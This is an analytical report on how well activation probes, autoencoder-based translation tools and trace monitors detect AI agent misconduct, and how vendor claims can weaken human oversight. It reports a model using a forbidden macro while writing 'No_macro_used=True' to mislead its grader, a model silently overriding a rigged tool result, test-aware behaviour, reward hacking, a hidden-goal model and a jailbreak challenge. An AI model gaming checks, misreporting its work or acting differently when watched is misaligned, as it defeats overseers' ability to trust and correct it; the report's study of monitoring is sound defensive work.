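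Google DeepMind also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the cases it scored very high or very low, and Gemini judged the 8% in between. The combination had a lower estimated error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It can't catch misconduct that the probe confidently scores as innocent, because those cases never reach the language model. A vendor that sells a probe as a first stage should therefore report how much misconduct the probe clears without a second check.

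Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The work is good evidence that probes can filter incoming requests using little compute, but weaker evidence for products that claim to catch an agent's bad intentions. Google DeepMind's probes looked for something in the user's text, and security experts could label many of the examples by reading them.

### Anthropic's probes

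Anthropic reports similar results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It compared linear probes with language models fine-tuned to spot harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use, the probes did about as well as the fine-tuned models on a fixed set of attempts to get around the safeguards. The low refusal rate makes this comparison more useful to a buyer than an AUROC.

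The probes did worse when they read fewer of the model's layers, so a vendor with partial access to a model may not match these results. Reading all the layers adds little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the model takes roughly 54 billion, by the common estimate of two operations per parameter.

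### What a probe may have learned instead

The most common reason to doubt a probe is that it may have learned the topic instead of the behaviour. The average-score probe may have done this, since it flagged about 1% of ordinary requests but 11.4% of short, innocent questions about security. A vendor that tested it only on ordinary requests could truthfully advertise the 1% figure.

The remedy is to test on innocent cases that share the topic. For the refund agent, these would be refunds after day 30 for machines that really had broken, including some where the customer was rude or vague. The vendor should also include dishonest cases that differ from the usual ones. If every dishonest example involves an expensive coffee machine, a probe that learned to detect coffee machines would pass the test.

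Labels cause a different problem when the vendor claims to detect intent. Order records can show that the agent used the wrong code, but not whether it knew the code was wrong. To get labels for intent, a vendor might instruct the model to lie in some examples and be honest in others. The probe could then learn to recognise the instruction, which would be absent when an agent misbehaved unprompted. A vendor could instead have a language model read each trace and label the intent. That would provide few examples of misconduct that the trace doesn't reveal, which is the case a buyer most wants a probe for.

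Goodfire's headline is "Models know when they're reward hacking", but in the summary below it, Goodfire claims only that a clear internal signal "accompanies" reward hacking. A signal that reliably accompanies cheating would be a useful alarm even if nobody could show that the model knew it was cheating. A buyer should therefore ask for detection rates on cheating that people confirmed from the code, and treat the word "know" as an interpretation.

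Probes sometimes transfer to new material better than these problems suggest. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) describes probes that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained on simple English templates to read facts, such as Greg being a nurse, from a model's activations. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. However, facts like Greg's job are stated in the text, so they are much easier to label than an agent's intentions.

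Probes can also fail when someone tries to evade them or when training puts pressure on the activations they read.

### The text-only baseline

A probe that reads activations should have to beat a classifier that reads only the text. The vendor should train both on the same examples and labels, test them on the same held-out cases, and set them to the same false-positive rate. Without this comparison, a buyer can't tell whether the probe scored well only because the misconduct was obvious from the text.

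Li and colleagues trained probes to detect reasoning steps in security analyses and compared them with classifiers that read the same text. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but the classifiers did about as well, with no statistically significant differences. The probes also had no larger advantage over the classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses another model had written. They were therefore probably picking up what the text said, and the result gives no reason to think they had found hidden reasoning.

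That test somewhat favoured the text classifiers, because the researchers had produced the labels by applying fixed rules to the text. A fairer test for a monitoring product would use labels from outside the text, such as the retailer's order records.

The retailer should also report separately on dishonest refunds whose traces don't mention the misuse. Suppose the probe and the text classifier each catch 140 of 200 dishonest refunds, but 50 of the 200 have traces that don't mention the misuse, and the probe catches 30 of those while the text classifier catches five. Despite the equal totals, the probe detects misuse that the retailer would miss by reading the traces. If both catch only five of the 50, the probe's only advantage is its price. It can still be worth buying if the alternative is having a second language model read every run.

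### How model updates affect a probe

Changing the model breaks a probe more directly than it breaks a monitor that reads text. The weights in w each apply to a particular position in one model's list of activations. Another model may have a longer list, and even if the lists are the same length, the number in position 500 will generally mean something different. Sisodia describes monitoring model internals as tightly coupled to a specific architecture, and notes that developers train probes offline and set thresholds by hand. When the model changes, the vendor has to record new activations and fit a new probe.

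Fine-tuning is riskier in one respect, because the old probe keeps producing scores. In the two-activation example, suppose fine-tuning lowers the first activation by 0.8 on every refund. The two dishonest refunds used to fit the probe drop from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.60 and 0.35. The probe now misses the second, but the dashboard shows no error. The retailer would notice only by rerunning its known cases.

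A newly fitted probe needs a full test even if the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and found that individual versions could vary substantially. The vendor's test results should come from the exact version it delivers.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Probes score activations for a property someone chose in advance. Other tools describe activations in words, which could reveal problems nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Anthropic has used to examine its models before release.

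A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, called the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a few short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate. The researchers measure success as the share of variation in the activations that survives the journey through text:

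share recovered = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variation. The score doesn't indicate whether the lost part contained information a monitor needed.

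This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at each point. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

One example resembles the refund agent's false reason code. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the autoencoder's text described it as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone who searched the script could have found the macro, but the autoencoder's text added a possible motive, which a buyer would want to confirm by other means.

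### Checking the translations

To check whether the two models had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The reconstructor's accuracy fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflected something that influenced the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it shouldn't have worked at all if the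 description had been unrelated to the model's plan.

Other interpretability tools can provide a further check. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much different internal features contributed to an output, supported this. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive. A product that searched the text for the word "deception" would still have raised an alert.

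The autoencoder's descriptions often contain false statements, and more training didn't reduce the rate. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. These findings come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model believed.

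The researchers changed the situation and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions changed accordingly. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test more often when it was being tested, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. On seven of 16 evaluations, they indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts even though the model never wrote about it. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work also triggered the measure, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so even a sophisticated tool can mistake discussion of testing for suspicion of being tested. The researchers advise using these percentages only to compare conditions, since a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thought it had a 20% chance of being in a test.

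They also concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests of how informative the descriptions are, so the text-only baseline is as important for these tools as it is for probes.

Compute limits how much of a run the tool can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token run would take about five million. In the tests for suspicion, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. If the revealing part of a refund agent's run is 2% of the text, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 36% chance of missing it. Sampling seems to have missed suspicion in one of Anthropic's tests, where the autoencoder found it less often than it appeared in the model's writing.

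Methods that need less computation are also appearing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. They report that it reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, so a vendor would need to run its own tests before building a product on it.

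### How developers use these tools

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, methods that translate activations into text have become useful enough that Anthropic bases production monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has access to every activation in Anthropic's models and can retrain its tools when those models change, which few vendors can do. A vendor that sells activation monitoring as a company's main protection is claiming more than this team does, and should have stronger evidence.

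OpenAI also uses probes as the first of several stages in its internal monitoring. In a refund system, a probe could flag which refunds to hold for a closer look. The retailer could run a text monitor on a random sample of the refunds that the probe passed, which would help it notice if the probe stopped working.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool seems better suited to investigation than to continuous monitoring. In one test, AI agents used it to investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The agents could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model didn't reveal the key concept, so an investigation that finds nothing may have looked at the wrong layer. A retailer could use such a tool on the few refunds its other monitors flag, and treat the text it produces as a lead to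 check against order records.

### Realm Labs' challenge

Realm Labs' claim about its public challenge is useful to examine because it includes numbers. The company says more than 100 participants made over 2,000 attempts, and none breached the chatbot's fourth layer of defence. NSFOCUS reports that the participants included security testers from major companies, and that the challenge page was no longer accessible when it wrote its profile.

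No breaches in 2,000 attempts doesn't mean that the breach rate is zero. If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no breaches in n attempts would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 2,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.15%. A company that faced 10,000 similar attempts could therefore still see about 15 breaches.

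The attempts almost certainly weren't independent. Someone who tries 20 variations of one idea has tested something closer to one approach than to 20. Counting participants instead of attempts avoids that problem. With 100 participants, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would succeed after a similar amount of effort is about 3%. If 100 such people attacked a retailer's agent, up to about three might get through. A more skilled or persistent attacker could have a much better chance.

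Neither figure applies to the fourth layer alone, because the published totals don't show how many attempts reached it. If the first three layers stopped all but 50 attempts, the bound for the fourth would be nearly 6% per attempt, and allowing for repeated ideas would raise it further. The first three layers may have stopped most of the attempts, in which case a retailer that bought only the fourth would be buying something the challenge had barely tested.

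A chatbot that refused every message would also have passed the challenge. The figures apply to one chatbot in the autumn of 2025, and that chatbot may not have used Prism. The participants were outsiders trying to break through, so the result gives no information about an agent that chooses a false reason code on its own.

Realm could make the result more useful by publishing the number of attempts that reached each layer and the share of innocent requests that each layer blocked at the same settings. It could also run the same attempts against a chatbot whose fourth layer was a text classifier. If no attempt breached that chatbot either, the challenge would provide no evidence that reading activations had made the difference.

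## What overstated claims do to human oversight

A retailer that believed nobody could get past Realm's fourth layer might stop requiring staff approval for "faulty" refunds after day 30. If the belief were wrong, the retailer would be less protected than before it bought the product.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether overstated marketing weakens human oversight, for example by giving reviewers different sales claims about the same monitor and comparing how much misconduct they catch. The claim that it does is therefore an inference, and some of its steps have stronger evidence than others.

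| Step | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers defer to a fluent trace | Experiments, which mostly find more trust but disagree about how much harm follows |
| Staff take a quiet dashboard as evidence of safety | A small experiment on a similar task |
| Managers drop permission limits or action checks | Argument only |
| Someone files a logged trace as the reason for a decision | Argument, plus an experiment on how people misread traces |
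| A vendor's claim causes any of these | Inference |

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people to do the monitoring, the job they do worst. It also cites Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms amount to rubber stamps in practice.

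Medicine provides some of the clearest measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and others had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

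A vendor's demonstration may build credibility in much the same way, by using examples chosen because they work. But the experiment compared right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show how much the ten good ones contributed.

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

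A person who reviews refund alerts often gets conflicting automated advice. The monitor's flag suggests that the refund is improper, while the agent's trace may justify it. Reviewers would block legitimate refunds by deferring to the flag and release improper ones by deferring to the trace. Nobody seems to have measured which they follow.

### What traces do to people's judgement

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was right. The 2021 study predates reasoning models, so Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with traces from DeepSeek R1.

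In the study, 125 high school graduates each judged AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
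| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so these figures don't support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". The results for explanations written to defend the answer fit that claim better, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

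A company that reviews alerts needs to know how many honest and how many dishonest refunds its reviewers release. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws on older monitoring research to distinguish between getting better at telling good cases from bad and becoming more willing to approve everything. Reviewers who dismiss more alerts after reading traces will release more honest refunds, which looks like an improvement, but they may also release more dishonest ones.

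In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten logic problems with AI help. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11. The summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale without improving performance.

People who saw full traces did worse, solving 5.46 problems, but they thought they had solved about as many as the others did. This result is harder to interpret because the full traces came from a different, smaller model, and people had to press a button to see its answer. The two models gave the same number of right answers on these problems, but their explanations may have differed in quality. The comparison between summaries and plain answers is more reliable because it used one model throughout.

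*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a review desk's work. In it, 752 people made simulated hiring decisions. In the second half, participants knew each candidate's score for personality fit, the most important factor, and knew that the AI didn't have it. They made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again.

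Participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Knowing the personality score improved their accuracy by 18.2% without reasoning, but by only 15.0% with extensive reasoning. This reduction was small, but it occurred even though participants had committed to a decision before they saw the AI's. A retailer's staff also know things its agent doesn't, such as that a batch of coffee machines came back with broken pumps.

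Agents' records of their actions can mislead people too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked an agent to order a pizza and believed its log, which listed three items added to the cart when only two had been added. In later tests, people who accepted wrong answers often justified this by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants.

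Traces and summaries therefore seem to increase people's trust fairly reliably, while the harm to their decisions ranges from none to modest. The participants also mostly did artificial tasks for about an hour, and someone reviewing their two-hundredth alert of the week may well behave differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the whole field for consisting mostly of controlled tests like these and largely conceptual work.

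### When a trace makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and others argued in 2023 that explanations reduce overreliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. Citing that work, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) say in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that people check answers only when doing so takes little enough effort. Their own experiment gives some support for showing people traces.

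In one study, 50 people reviewed AI solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained one deliberate mistake. With a plain step-by-step trace, people located the mistake 95.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the solution began with the answer. They also raised fewer false alarms with the trace, at 7.7% against 12.5%. The first comparison is a little unfair, because an answer-first solution has few steps in which to locate a mistake. The samples are also small, since 95.5% looks like 21 out of 22.

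More elaborate formats didn't help in the same way. People most often preferred a format that set out a plan and then followed it, but with it they located only 57.1% of mistakes and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions. A vendor that chooses its dashboard layout by customer preference could make reviewers worse at their job.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones. Lim and colleagues put the mistake in the text, where a careful reader could find it, while the participants in the hiring experiment had to weigh a fact that the text couldn't contain. A trace that includes the line "the customer reports a broken pump" is useful if the customer's message is beside it, because the reviewer can compare the two in seconds, but much less useful if the reviewer has to open another system to find the message.

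### Quiet dashboards

A dashboard shows no alerts when the agent behaves well, but also when the monitor misses misconduct or isn't running on the relevant runs. If the refund agent misuses the "faulty" code four times in a week and the monitor catches or misses each case independently, the chance of a week without alerts is about 0.4% with 75% recall and 66% with 10% recall. A week without alerts is good evidence that the agent behaved well only if the retailer has recently measured the monitor's recall.

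The best evidence on how people respond to such silence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no difference, although better programmers caught more. Every hidden defect came with a passed check, so the study can't show how many misses the passed check caused.

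In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions reports. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. A longer run of success might still make people less careful. One participant in the researchers' earlier interviews said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Nobody seems to have followed reviewers through months without problems, which is the situation a company would be in.

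In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's trace monitors raised no alerts because the company wasn't running them on those tests. The public accounts don't establish that anyone took the lack of alerts as reassurance, or that a marketing claim played any part.

### Dropped limits and checks

There seems to be no public case of a company removing permission limits because it had bought a trace monitor. But a company might do so, because holding refunds for approval costs money and annoys customers, and a vendor's promise that its product catches bad intentions gives a manager a reason to stop requiring approval.

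*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that companies still need people to assess agents while they run, because testing in advance can't cover every sequence of actions and reviewing outputs alone misses errors. This supports keeping human oversight but doesn't show how often managers remove it.

An invented example shows why replacing an existing check with a monitor is much riskier than using both. Suppose a retailer receives 20 dishonest refund requests a month, staff approval stops 90% of them, and the monitor stops 75%. If the two miss different cases at random, an average of one request every two months gets past both. If the manager drops staff approval, five get through every month, ten times as many as before, even though the monitor works just as well.

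### Filing the trace as the reason

Earlier tests found that a trace can omit what drove an answer. Readers may also misunderstand what it includes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates traces in which two open-weight models solved simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 questions, participants had to choose which of four sentences had influenced a later one. A sentence counted as influential if deleting it made the model write something substantially different there.

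Participants identified the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, that sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would treat as filler. The test covered how sentences influence each other, not how they influence the final answer, so it doesn't prove that auditors would misidentify the reason for a refund. But it is a good reason not to let someone highlight one sentence in a trace and record it as the cause.

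The consequences for audits are still debated. *Beyond Accuracy* describes traces as the audit trail that later control decisions are based on, so a mistaken reason could affect more than the original case. If the file records "customer reported a fault" as the reason for 50 refunds, a manager might spend money on better packaging when the real problem is the date check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* acknowledges the objection that "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning" and proposes judging records through interventions and comparisons, never by inspection alone.

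### From a vendor's claim to a reviewer's behaviour

Marketing could affect oversight by raising trust before anyone sees a trace. Fernandes and colleagues note that providers market traces as tools for transparency. There is some evidence that trust, in turn, affects behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported more trust in an AI assistant were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78. Those correlations use average behaviour at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts what an individual will do.

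Beck and colleagues similarly found that people who liked AI and automation, as measured a week before the task, missed more of the AI's errors. But people may like AI for many reasons, and the researchers didn't change anyone's attitude, so the attitude itself may not have caused the missed errors.

Information about an AI's accuracy can probably change how well people use it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Doctors who saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a reliability rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both together, so the rating may account for the whole improvement. The information was also intended to be accurate, and a misleading claim may not lower scores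 by the same amount.

A manager may also decide to cut the review team first and then look for a product whose marketing justifies the decision. In that case, correcting the claim wouldn't bring the reviewers back.

A large buyer could test this inference by giving half of its reviewers the vendor's sales sheet and the other half the measured recall and false-positive rate, then mixing known cases of misconduct into both groups' alerts. The buyer would need roughly 300 judgements of known cases per group to detect a difference between catching 80% and 70% of them, and more if each reviewer judged many of these cases.

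### The opposite error

A company that has been oversold a monitor may also wrongly decide that traces are worthless. In the retailer's trial, giving up traces would have meant missing 20 more of the 200 known cases.

People under-use AI advice as well as over-use it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. The paper attributes much of the under-use to people's overconfidence in their own information.

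Attempts to make people more sceptical can overshoot. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways of reducing excessive reliance on a language model's advice. They worked, but mostly by making people rely less on the advice even when it was useful. Reviewers whose training teaches only that traces are unfaithful might likewise ignore a sentence that openly describes skipping the date check.

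### One review shift

In this invented example, a monitor raises 240 alerts during a shift, and 12 of them identify dishonest refunds. The monitor has 75% recall, so there are 16 dishonest refunds in all. Three reviewers each have 390 minutes for alerts after breaks and meetings, a total of 1,170. Checking the order and reading the trace takes six minutes per alert.

The three reviewers can read 195 of the 240 alerts, which leaves 45 unread. If the manager believes the monitor needs little supervision and moves one reviewer to other work, 110 go unread. In the third column, all three reviewers stay but check the order records first, which takes four minutes. The records show whether the machine was faulty in 144 cases, so the reviewers read the trace only in the other 96.

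| | Three reviewers | Two reviewers | Three reviewers, records first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes available | 1,170 | 780 | 1,170 |
| Average minutes per alert | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Alerts read | 195 | 130 | 240 |
| Alerts unread | 45 | 110 | 0 |
| Real alerts read, out of 12 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Dishonest refunds recognised, out of 16 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 9.6 |

The last two rows are averages over many shifts. They assume that reviewers read alerts in no particular order and recognise 80% of the real ones they read. Three reviewers recognise 49% of the dishonest refunds and two recognise 33%, although the monitor was sold on its 75% recall.

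The reviewers could also try to get through all 240 alerts by spending less than five minutes on each. The dashboard would then show an empty queue, but the 80% would probably fall. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, although that doesn't prove the extra time is why they caught it.

The retailer also has to decide what happens to unread alerts. If the payment system releases the flagged refunds at the end of the shift, leaving an alert unread has the same effect as approving the refund. If the system holds them, 45 customers wait until the next day, and after five such shifts the backlog is 225, nearly a full shift's alerts. A manager who sees only the number of confirmed cases won't notice either problem, so the daily report should include the number of unread alerts.

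### Practices for a review team

**Seeded test alerts** are known cases that a company mixes into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. No experiment seems to have tested them on people who oversee AI agents, but they let a company measure how often its reviewers catch bad cases, which it otherwise can't see. Suppose the retailer adds ten dishonest refunds a week, and after four weeks the reviewers have caught 32 of 40. That is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%, and the test takes an hour of review time a week. Some of the seeded cases should have persuasive traces, and the retailer should add innocent ones too, so that reviewers don't learn to reject anything unusual.

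Seeded alerts may also keep people attentive, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had six people and partly different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, seeding alerts once a quarter would do little to keep people attentive.

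In the hiring experiment, displayed reasoning increased agreement with the AI even when people decided first. Having reviewers judge an action before reading its trace is still worthwhile because it preserves their initial verdict. If traces change a reviewer's verdict on 30 seeded alerts and 20 of the changes are for the worse, the retailer has learned that its traces are misleading its staff and can reserve the traces for cases the records don't settle.

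The trial with 72 doctors supports showing reviewers how reliable the monitor is, at least when a rating for each case accompanies the overall figure. Each rating the doctors saw was an average from three language models from different families. A retailer could show its reviewers the monitor's recall and false-positive rate from the latest retest, along with a second model's assessment of each alert.

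In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. An agent's trace often contains only one side of the case, so a second model could write the other. The experiment was small, so the retailer should try this on seeded alerts first.

Beck and colleagues found that people corrected the AI less often when they had to type in the right figure for each correction. Accuracy didn't fall, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. But if confirming misconduct requires a long form and dismissing an alert takes one click, tired reviewers have a reason to dismiss. The retailer could make both verdicts equally easy by requiring reviewers to write one sentence for either.

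Korbak and colleagues recommend several layers of monitoring that ideally fail in different ways. For the retailer, the controls that don't depend on traces could be a cap on what the agent may pay, an automatic comparison with the order history, and staff approval for late "faulty" refunds. If a manager wants to remove one of these controls, the retailer can first keep it running for a month and count the dishonest refunds it stopped that the monitor missed.

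## Writing a supportable claim into a contract

Suppose the retailer wants to buy a monitor that its vendor advertises with the phrase "see why your agent decided". The retailer can't test that claim, and would struggle to show a breach if the product failed. Before they sign, the retailer and vendor need to agree on a narrower claim and the evidence for it.

### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose a short form for this purpose, called a licensing statement. "Licensing" here refers to which conclusions the evidence permits, not to software licences. They designed the form for researchers, but a buyer could ask a vendor to fill one in.

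The statement begins with the property claimed, its definition and its scope, including how the researchers chose their cases. It then gives the access tier, the material examined, the version of the monitor and the baseline for comparison. Finally, it lists every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict that the claim depends on, and marks each one supported, unsupported or assumed. A link is unsupported if a test failed to establish it, and assumed if nobody has tested it. For each assumed link, the statement should describe a way to test it.

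A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

### The tutoring assistant

Li and colleagues illustrate the form with a university that audits how a tutoring assistant, DeepSeek-14B, responds to misleading claims about what an expert believes. The university wants records that reflect how the assistant computed its answers. It also wants a monitor that detects when the expert's supposed opinion has influenced an answer. The evidence comes from the experiment in which a monitor classified all 22 cases correctly.

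| Link | Mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model to trace | Unsupported | 73% of the traces mention the expert, but no test tied those mentions to the model's computation |
| Trace to answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the traces to see whether the answers changed |
| Trace and answer to monitor | Supported | The monitor was right on 22 of 22 cases, against 50% for guessing |

The university may use the monitor to flag influenced answers. It may treat the answers as based on the written reasoning only if the middle link holds. It may not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

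The perfect score doesn't help with that last use, because the final answers alone were enough to achieve it.

Even the licensed claim is narrow. With 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 84.6% to 100%. The cases were chosen using results from a separate experiment on the model's activations, so they aren't a sample of ordinary questions. The paper's main text licenses the monitor for "cases like these", but the fuller statement in the appendix limits it to the evaluated set. A buyer wants a promise about future cases, so its test set should resemble them as closely as possible.

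The form lets a vendor that has tested nothing mark every link "assumed" and call its claim conditionally licensed, but requires one that ran an honest test with an inconclusive result to write "not licensed". This weakness matters more in a contract than in a research paper, so the retailer should treat an assumed link as no promise. Li and colleagues also don't set a minimum amount of evidence for "supported", so the contract needs to include the numbers themselves.

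### From slogan to promise

If the refund agent runs on a hosted model, "see why your agent decided" depends on three links that neither company can test. The raw trace would have to reflect the model's computation, the payment would have to depend on that trace, and the summary on the dashboard would have to preserve what mattered. What they can test is whether the monitor flags false reason codes when it reads the summary and the agent's actions. A promise based on that test could look like this, with invented figures:

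> The monitor flags refunds that the agent codes as "faulty" when neither the customer's message nor the order history reports a fault. This promise covers the agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra at medium reasoning effort, with reasoning summaries on and the other settings in Schedule B. In November 2026, the retailer tested the monitor on 200 such refunds that the vendor had not seen. The monitor flagged 150 of them (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 80%). It also flagged 50 of 10,000 proper refunds (0.5%, interval 0.4% to 0.7%). The monitor reads at least 98% of refund runs before payment. The promise expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if anyone changes an item in Schedule B. The reasoning text on the dashboard is a summary from the model's developer, and the vendor does not promise that it gives the agent's reasons.

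In a month with 10,000 refunds, 20 of them improper, the retailer could expect about 15 real alerts and 49 false ones. It can use these numbers to plan staffing, which it couldn't do with the slogan.

Each detail in the promise rules out a way for the vendor to keep its word without protecting the retailer.

| Detail | What a vendor could do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Quote a result from an older model that wrote longer traces |
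| Behaviour | Count only misconduct that the agent openly describes |
| Test set | Report results on the cases it used to adjust the monitor |
| Recall | Advertise "detection" after a handful of catches |
| False-positive rate | Flag nearly everything |
| Coverage | Leave the riskiest runs unread |
| Expiry | Keep advertising the figure after the agent has changed |

### Setting a pass mark

The vendor shouldn't promise to catch 150 of 200 cases on every retest. Even if the monitor's true recall stayed at exactly 75%, it would catch fewer than 150 nearly half the time by chance.

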